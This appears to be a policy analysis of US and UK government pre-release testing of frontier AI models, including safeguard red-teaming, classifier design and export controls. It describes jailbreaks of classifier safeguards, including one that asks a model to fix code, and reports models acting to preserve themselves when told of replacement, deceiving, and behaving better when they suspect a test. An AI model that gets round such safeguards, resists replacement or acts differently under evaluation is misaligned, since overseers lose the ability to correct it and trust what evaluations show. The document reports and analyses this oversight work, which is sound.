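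Anthropic depended on governments for some tests. It ran no specific chemical-weapons tests and drew on the institutes' analysis instead. Since February 2024 it has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, to test for nuclear and radiological risks. The agency knows more about these risks than Anthropic does, but it shares only general guidance and high-level results because the details are sensitive.

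Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would help people make such weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections, including **constitutional classifiers**. Each is a separate AI model that reads what users send and what the main model writes back. Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what isn't, then has an AI generate many examples of both and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The classifier scores how harmful each exchange looks, and the system blocks exchanges that score above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more dangerous answers but also blocks more harmless ones, such as answers to biology students' questions.

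Anthropic's accounts differ on what governments did with the next model, Opus 4.1. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025), published that August, says the company ran no new pre-deployment evaluations with government partners, because the model was only a small improvement on Opus 4. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published a month later, says both institutes evaluated several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models "like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1" before deployment.

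The addendum most likely refers to tests of Opus 4.1's abilities, and the later post to tests of the classifiers around it. The institutes could have kept attacking those classifiers even if nobody in government measured what the model itself could do.

Skipping an ability test was defensible. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, for example, compared with 16 for Opus 4, and it did slightly worse than Opus 4 on several AI research tasks. But Anthropic itself judged the upgrade to be small, and in 2024 it had shared an upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both institutes.

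### What came with the safeguard tests

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the institutes. Anthropic's was the post on classifiers, and OpenAI's was *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Anthropic says it gave both institutes the access it describes. OpenAI lists what it gave UK AISI for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. Those tests began in May and covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer for its user.

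| | Anthropic, to CAISI and UK AISI | OpenAI, to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Several early versions of the classifiers, then newer ones as Anthropic improved them | Non-public prototypes |
| Models | A range from no protection to full safeguards, plus helpful-only versions | Helpful-only versions with certain protections removed |
| Documents | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, internal safeguards reports, detailed content rules | Internal policy on biological misuse, details of safeguard design |
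| Live data | Classifier scores | Reasoning text of the models that monitor for misuse |
| Contact | Daily in critical phases | Meetings about once a week |

OpenAI also switched off individual protections at UK AISI's request or built special configurations for it, and suspended its account-banning system so that testers would not lose access during testing. Anthropic doesn't number its classifier versions or specify which institute had access to which version.

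Testers need fewer attempts when they can switch protections on and off. Suppose an attack gets past the model's trained refusals half the time, past the input filter one time in five and past the output filter one time in ten. If these chances are independent, it gets past all three once in a hundred attempts. A tester working against the full system needs about 1,000 attempts to see ten successes, and may not know which layer stopped the other 990. A tester who can test each layer alone needs about 20, 50 and 100 attempts to see ten successes against each, or 170 in all.

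A request worded to fool one filter may well fool another, so the chances of getting past each one are unlikely to be fully independent. Testers therefore still have to try the complete system at the end. Anthropic describes a similar progression, in which its testers developed attacks on unprotected models and then refined them against increasingly strong defences.

Live scores speed up the work because they show testers how close a blocked request came to being allowed, when they would otherwise learn only that it was blocked. The reasoning text of OpenAI's monitors helps in a similar way, and can show what a monitor overlooked. Charnock and colleagues already count seeing a filter's responses as grey-box access, so in this respect the institutes went beyond ordinary querying.

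Real attackers don't have the inside information or the protection from account bans that UK AISI's testers had. OpenAI notes that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder to find without the inside information. A jailbreak found this way shows that a weakness exists, but not how likely an outsider is to find it. To measure that, testers would have to start again under ordinary conditions, with no documents and with account bans active.

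### Weaknesses found and fixed

The testers found weaknesses in both companies' systems, and both companies made changes. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August. OpenAI responded by changing its products, fixing how it enforces its rules, and training its classifiers further. UK AISI then attacked the new version, and the cycle repeated through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

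According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full system was much stronger by the end. The institute could still find universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. Someone outside the company who tried the same thing would probably lose their account before succeeding. Account monitoring is therefore part of the defence, but it protects less well against an attacker who can spread the attempts over many accounts.

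Anthropic similarly fixed some weaknesses one by one. After one universal jailbreak, however, it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, which is hard to do in the last week before a launch.

CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT agent. Early access helped it understand how the system was built, and it then attacked the version OpenAI had released. It found two vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session with the agent. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.

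CAISI at first believed that other protections in the product would stop anyone from exploiting these vulnerabilities. After further analysis, it built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. A team with only a few days might well have stopped at the first conclusion. OpenAI's account also suggests that CAISI found the flaws after the product's release, which would mean that early access helped CAISI find them but didn't protect the first users.

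Nearly all of this information comes from the companies, which chose what to publish. Neither company's post gives attack success rates before and after the changes, so readers can't tell how much safer the systems became. The institutes published little more. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mostly refers readers to the companies' posts.

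By contrast, the success rate of UK AISI's jailbreak was made public after the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There is good reason to withhold details of attacks on a live product, but success rates alone would help attackers much less, and the institutes could probably have published some.

### A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

On 22 September 2025, ten days after the two posts appeared, UK AISI got access to a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic launched the model on 29 September, according to Promptfoo (2025), a company that tests AI software. UK AISI therefore had at most seven days to test the snapshot and write up its findings, which Anthropic published in the system card. Five of those were working days, a quarter of the EU Code's 20. Charnock and colleagues say that UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week.

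Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* acknowledges that both groups sent their summaries "on fairly short notice". It calls the snapshots late, although the version of UK AISI's summary it prints refers to "an early snapshot". Anthropic compared the snapshots with the model it released and found no significant differences in the behaviour under study. If so, the short period at least meant that UK AISI tested something very close to the public model.

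The evidence for Claude Sonnet 4 is weaker. Charnock and colleagues report that its outside evaluators had one week of access, citing the Claude 4 system card. But in the card's section on third-party assessments, Anthropic mentions government tests only of Opus 4 and doesn't say how long they lasted. Elsewhere in the card, it mentions three days of testing on both models by biosecurity staff from Deloitte, a consulting firm. Government testers may have had Sonnet 4 for a week, or they may not have tested it at all before release.

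The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used its week with Sonnet 4.5 to study misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. This differs from measuring abilities or attacking safeguards. AISI calls such tests "nascent" and considers them much harder than tests of ability, because testers must find out whether a model will misbehave given the chance, not just whether it can.

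The institute put Sonnet 4.5 in invented situations in which it learned that it would be replaced. The model acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Opus 4.1. In 16.6 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 remarked without prompting that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Opus 4.1. This makes the result less reassuring, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

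A longer testing period could have helped to separate these explanations, for example by giving the testers time to build more realistic scenarios and see whether the good behaviour continued. UK AISI called its work a "preliminary exploration". It had only begun to check the results by changing important features of the scenarios, and it was still working to make them more realistic and rigorous. It warned that the percentages were useful for comparing models but did not show how often a model would behave this way in normal use.

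The institute also built its tests on a tool Anthropic had shared and a scenario it had published. That was sensible with only a week available, but it made the tests less independent of the company.

Sonnet 4.5 did not deceive in any of Apollo's tasks, while comparison models did so in up to 12 per cent of cases on some tasks. Apollo was equally cautious about this result. It found that, in at least some cases, the model behaved more honestly when its reasoning raised the possibility that it was being tested, and it could not rule out that this partly explained the low rate.

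UK AISI continued this work after the launch, and on 26 November it published results for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller report that adds GPT-5. The researchers had each model play a research assistant inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's models, but not of GPT-5. OpenAI had let the institute read the reasoning of the monitors that guard GPT-5, which is necessary for testing safeguards, but GPT-5's own reasoning would have been more useful for this study.

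## The renewed US agreements of May 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had been sharing unreleased models with CAISI since 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would do the same. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's 2025 AI strategy, and directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

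### The announcement and its coverage

Like the 2024 memoranda, the new agreements have not been made public. The public sources are NIST's five-paragraph announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and press reports, which sometimes claim more than the announcement does.

NIST doesn't name the companies whose agreements CAISI renegotiated. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic, which is almost certainly right. NIST also doesn't say which terms changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the two companies now give CAISI more access than before or less.

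Other details added by the press are less reliable. NIST writes that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", but Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) says outright that the models "will be tested" there. Rozen, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the companies would "hand over" new models, which could suggest that the government receives the weights, but NIST doesn't describe how testers access the models. Rozen also wrote that officials wanted to identify threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse", while the announcement mentions only national security in general.

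The agreements widened the testing, but the administration had kept the 2024 arrangement going throughout 2025, and companies still take part by choice. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) nonetheless called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. On 11 May, Rozen found an error page in its place, and the link later redirected to CAISI's own site. The department gave no reason. NIST's current list of CAISI news also omits the agreements. However, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that two people familiar with CAISI's work told the AI policy publication Transformer that the testing continued.

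### What the companies agreed to

NIST says the agreements "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available". This wording allows testing but does not guarantee it, and NIST mentions neither a minimum number of days nor a rule for which models qualify. An evaluation could also take place before a model is "publicly available" but after selected partners have started using it.

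The agreements also cover assessment after release, as the 2024 memoranda did. By then the finished filters and account monitoring are running, so testers can attack the same system that criminals would.

"Targeted research" is the vaguest term. NIST says the research is meant to assess capabilities better and improve AI security, but names no projects. It might include work like that in a post on CAISI's research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. For example, an agent that finds the answer to a hacking challenge online gets credit for a skill it may not have. Working out how often this happens is easier when no launch date is approaching.

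NIST writes that "developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", so that CAISI can measure dangerous abilities thoroughly. In 2024, the institute's only documented use of a helpful-only Claude was to grade another model's answers, but by 2026 testing models without full safeguards seems to have become common.

NIST says only that companies do this "frequently", and doesn't specify which companies or which protections they remove. NIST's later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a Chinese model with American ones whose "system-level safeguards" were off. That phrase probably refers to filters and other protections around the model. If so, the American models may still have refused some requests, as they were trained to, and their scores could slightly understate their abilities.

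In return for access, the companies get information and suggestions for what NIST calls voluntary product improvements. They can ignore the suggestions. Transformer observed that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or the companies or the government may have chosen not to disclose what it found.

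### Other agencies and classified tests

Staff from other parts of government may join the evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts that CAISI convenes. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group began in November 2024 with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories, and the Defense Department the National Security Agency (NSA). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

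The task force's founding plan included new test methods and joint risk assessments and attacks on models. This goes further than the help US AISI got with o1, when specialists from the NSA and another agency read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts. But NIST doesn't say how many evaluations other agencies have joined, or whether their staff use the models directly.

Classified testing lets these agencies use classified information they hold. The government classifies information when its disclosure could damage national security, and only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may see it. They have to work with it on computers approved for that purpose, which are usually cut off from the internet.

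A tester therefore can't type a secret question into an ordinary API, because that would send the secret to the company's servers. Either the government runs a copy of the model on its own secure machines, or the company runs one for it in a secure data centre. The first option would give the government the weights, though testers might still see only the model's answers. NIST doesn't say which option the agreements provide for.

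Classified testing lets the government ask better questions. If it wants to know whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, it can ask about textbook physics in an open test. In a classified test, weapons scientists can ask about the steps they know actually stop people and check the answers against real designs. The NSA could similarly test a model on a software flaw that nobody has made public, so the solution can't have been in the training data.

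When testing is classified, the public may never see the questions or the scores, or learn that the test took place, and outside scientists can't check the work. Readers of the 2024 report on o1 could see that the institutes had given two different scores for the same set of hacking tasks. In a classified report, only a few cleared officials could catch such a mistake.

Secrecy can also make problems harder to fix. Anthropic already receives only general guidance and high-level results from the government's nuclear tests of its models. A company that learns its model failed, but not on which questions, has to guess what to change.

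CAISI may not be in charge of the classified work. Its mandate, as posted by NIST, is to lead *unclassified* evaluations and to coordinate with the military and intelligence agencies on others. Some of those agencies also have their own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The NSA, for example, breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. NIST doesn't say whether an agency that gets a model without safeguards to test may also use it for other purposes.

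### More than 40 evaluations

NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 "such evaluations", some of them on "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". That is about two a month if the count begins with the August 2024 agreements.

"Such" refers to the previous sentence, which covers pre-release tests, post-release assessments and other research, so the 40 may include many tests of models already public. NIST doesn't say how many involved unreleased models.

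It doesn't list the models either. The best-documented American cases from 2024 and 2025 are o1-preview, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's classifiers and ChatGPT agent. If each of these counts once, more than 30 evaluations remain unidentified. But it's unclear what counts as one evaluation. If CAISI tests three checkpoints of one model for both hacking and biology, it could count that as one evaluation, three or six. The total probably excludes its tests of Chinese models, since the sentence giving the total is about agreements with developers, but NIST doesn't say so explicitly.

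The unreleased models mentioned in the announcement could include Mythos, which Anthropic was still limiting to selected organisations in early May. Others might have been waiting for a launch, or their developers might have abandoned them. They could also be models that a company built only for its own use, which would mean that CAISI sometimes sees systems the public never gets. The announcement is consistent with all of these possibilities.

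NIST does not say how long the evaluations took. One could be an afternoon of automated questions or two months of expert attacks, so the total number of evaluations is weak evidence of how closely CAISI examined any particular model.

### A narrower mandate

In 2024, US AISI planned to work with the companies to measure and reduce risks, and to suggest safety improvements together with UK AISI. The TRAINS Taskforce began that November with a broad list of concerns: nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, "and more".

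Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025 and changed its emphasis. Its mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and guard against foreign regulation that the United States considers burdensome. The May 2026 agreements fit this emphasis, since one of their stated purposes is to help the government understand international competition in AI.

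CAISI has good reasons to concentrate on a few dangers. Cyberattacks and biological attacks could do enormous harm, and testers can get fairly clear answers about them, such as whether a model breaks into a practice network. CAISI is also small. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

The word "demonstrable" favours risks that a test can show in advance, but some serious risks are hard to show that way. A model that pursues aims of its own may behave well whenever it suspects a test, as UK AISI feared when Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly said it might be in one. The mandate's examples also omit skill at AI research, although US AISI measured it in both of its 2024 reports. That skill matters most inside the company, where staff can use a model to build its successor. Testing whether a model knows how to make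 a nerve agent does not show what employees are doing with the unfiltered version.

The words "such as" leave the list open, and CAISI's work is wider than the three examples given. Since it was last renamed, CAISI has issued guidance on preparing for incidents while developers train and evaluate models. The examples also omit nuclear risks, but the Energy Department tests for those.

### The June 2026 order to stop publishing

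On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's article. The pause was to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier to create a voluntary review of new models. CAISI could still test models and share its findings within the government.

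The instruction isn't public. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the pause. Transformer also reported that the administration had blocked the release of the centre's model assessments.

According to the Journal, officials had become worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. A report that explains exactly what a model does best could help such people choose which one to use. But Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

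Three weeks later, CAISI was publishing again, at least on Chinese models. NIST released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, nine days after CAISI finished the work. CAISI judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older. The joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed on 23 July. NIST's news list also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

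The reports on Chinese models reveal a little about American ones. In the Kimi K3 report, the institutes describe a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. On a set of 41 real flaws in browser software, the leading American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The report mostly leaves the American models unnamed, so readers can't tell which company's model is most dangerous.

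CAISI still publishes assessments of Chinese models and guidance on methods, including a draft on measuring how much AI help adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. ABC News carried a report in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is therefore too broad. But NIST's list has no report since June on a test of a particular American model. In practice, the limit still seems to hold for American models, though no official has publicly confirmed its scope or its end.

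The June order can't fully explain the lack of reports. The last full report on the list about an American model tested before release covers o1 and dates from December 2024, so CAISI had gone almost 18 months without publishing another when the White House issued the order. In 2025, the companies' own posts and system cards became the main source on what government testers did.

Even the reports on China may have become narrower. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that the latest reports leave this out. The published key findings on GLM-5.2 don't mention censorship or party talking points. Khanna also asked why his department had removed the documents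 about the May agreements and why CAISI couldn't publish its assessments.

The centre's instability has made it harder to resist such pressure. The White House removed director Collin Burns after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, ABC News reports. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to suit the industry. No law defines CAISI's duties, so the administration can change most of this without Congress. In June, the House science committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write those duties into law and raise the centre's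 funding to $20 million.

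## US government reviews of Claude Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

CAISI's testing agreements let developers decide whether to release their models. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market three days after their launch, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials had been alarmed since April, when Anthropic announced a model that it would not release to the public because of the model's hacking ability.

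### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to roughly 50 organisations so they could repair their software before attackers got similar tools. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

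Officials heard about the model before any partner received it. An Anthropic official quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) said the company had briefed senior people across the government on what the model could do in both attack and defence. Anthropic also held discussions with CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The following week, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed a briefing, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

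Neither account dates the first briefing or mentions government staff using the model. In a briefing, officials hear the results of the company's own tests and can't try anything the company didn't think of. CAISI may have tested the model by early May, but by then the partners had been using it for four weeks. Anthropic's staff had used it even earlier, since the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities by the day of the announcement.

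The government was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to relax its rules on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that label and considering a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them. The voluntary review that President Trump ordered on 2 June took this approach.

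### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking ability.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those hours were the government's, what access the government had, or whether any US agency measured the underlying model's abilities.

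It doesn't name CAISI in that statement either. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and their replacements, but CAISI could have tested the originals before the launch or during the dispute that followed. Testing before the launch seems more likely, because Anthropic and CAISI already had a testing agreement.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce's order therefore led to the withdrawal of a product whose safeguards the department's own testers at CAISI had probably examined.

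### The jailbreak that Amazon found

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Reuters, which obtained Lutnick's letter, he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (relayed in Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*).

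Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also notes that the abilities Amazon described were not cutting-edge.

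CyberScoop reports that Amazon's work convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to Fable's more dangerous abilities were imminent. This gave them a better argument than the vulnerabilities themselves did, because if someone could get past the safeguards within days, someone else might soon gain access to all of Mythos 5's abilities.

But a narrow jailbreak is weak evidence that a broad one is coming. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block a good deal of harmless work as a safety margin, and a jailbreak that unlocks only that work gives an attacker little. The company also doubts that any developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. If it is right, a policy of withdrawing every model that has one would stop almost all launches.

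The two sides had no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. It might score higher on ease and discoverability, because asking a model to fix code is a very common request.

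### A new use of export law

Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

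The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the legal basis. Lutnick relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern.

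Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, which seems to cover use of a model through an API. Congress is considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that Commerce currently can't. A regulation about particular countries' intelligence services is also a strange basis for a rule that covers all foreigners.

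One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, so the courts may never decide whether it had the power to impose them.

### What changed in 18 days

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, which makes the model less useful.

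CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own report on this. If the praise also covers the original safeguards, as Anthropic says, the department's own testers thought highly of the protections that Lutnick had found inadequate.

On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

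Anthropic also promised to give selected US agencies early access to future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would supply computing power and have its engineers work alongside the agencies, but it did not commit to a minimum number of days. The promise is to US agencies, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that UK AISI did not get the later Mythos 5.1.

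### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. UK AISI found that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework, because it could not carry out whole attacks on well-defended targets by itself.

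Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's abilities. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy then asked the company to begin with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June, Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's Sam Altman. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

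The preview began on 26 June, and Quartz (2026) reports that 20 partners had access. Altman had told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Cybersecurity Dive. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's milder public account, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback.

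CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The article doesn't give the length of the tests or the type of access. Some of the tests may have taken place during the preview, when the first partners already had the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

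OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives much more detail about other testers. Four private organisations had access from 3 June, more than a month before the general release. UK AISI received the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the rules and live classifier results, and for its alignment tests it could read Sol's full chain of thought. The card's sections on outside testing don't mention CAISI, although the GPT-5.5 card had a section on CAISI's cyber evaluation. The June instruction that CAISI stop publishing may explain the omission.

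Anthropic had lost Fable over a narrow jailbreak, which looks harsh next to UK AISI's results for OpenAI's Sol. In every round of testing, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, and some of them let Sol carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks it had received, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

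The cases differed in that OpenAI could make its repairs before the general release, and Roytburg and Nolan thought Sol was slightly weaker than Mythos 5. Still, if American officials knew of the British findings, they seem to have held OpenAI to a more lenient standard. If they didn't, they lacked the most important evidence about the safeguards they were reviewing.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

On 21 July, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model specialised in finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Google said it had made the model available to the government before release, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini doesn't say which agency received it, for how long or with what access.

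Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026), mentions governments only as users. It says that governments and trusted partners will get the model "soon" through CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code. The early access may therefore have been a head start for defenders rather than a safety test. CodeMender calls the model several times and combines the results into one report, so officials who had the model only in this form would have learned little about what it would do for an attacker. The announcement also describes a test without safety guardrails, but a Google team built it.

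### Power over release without a veto

The government did not need a veto in the testing agreements because Commerce could use export law against Anthropic whether or not the company had shared its models. Weeks of cooperation on Fable's safeguards did not protect Anthropic. The government issued the order after a report from Amazon, not because of its own test results.

Early access mattered more in OpenAI's case. The company showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do, and they asked it to limit the release. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, and it didn't answer Cybersecurity Dive's question about why it agreed. The order against Anthropic two weeks earlier must have made refusing look risky, though Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI called the limited preview the "strongest path to broader availability".

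Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping a release. Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners, so a company that had verified its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. According to Mayer Brown, the order also allowed American employees to use both models inside the company.

Critics call the result informal licensing. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describing a regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet, and the letter Anthropic received gave no details of the security concern. Officials could favour one company over another under such a system, and outsiders would struggle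 to prove it.

The administration rejects this description. After reports that it had approved the release of GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official pointed out that the 2 June order rules out mandatory licensing and that all testing is voluntary.

That seems correct as a statement of OpenAI's legal position. But it doesn't fit what happened to Anthropic, which needed a licence, or Lutnick's own announcement that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In practice, OpenAI also waited for the government's agreement before its wider launch.

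OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets a transparent and fair procedure. Congress has not passed such a law, and Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except to issue more private orders to individual companies.

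## The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409

The White House official who denied in July that OpenAI needed permission to release GPT-5.6 was relying on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order sets up a voluntary review of powerful models before release, separate from CAISI's own agreements with developers. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but most of the practical rules are in a framework that the administration completed in August and has not made public.

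### A secret threshold for hacking ability

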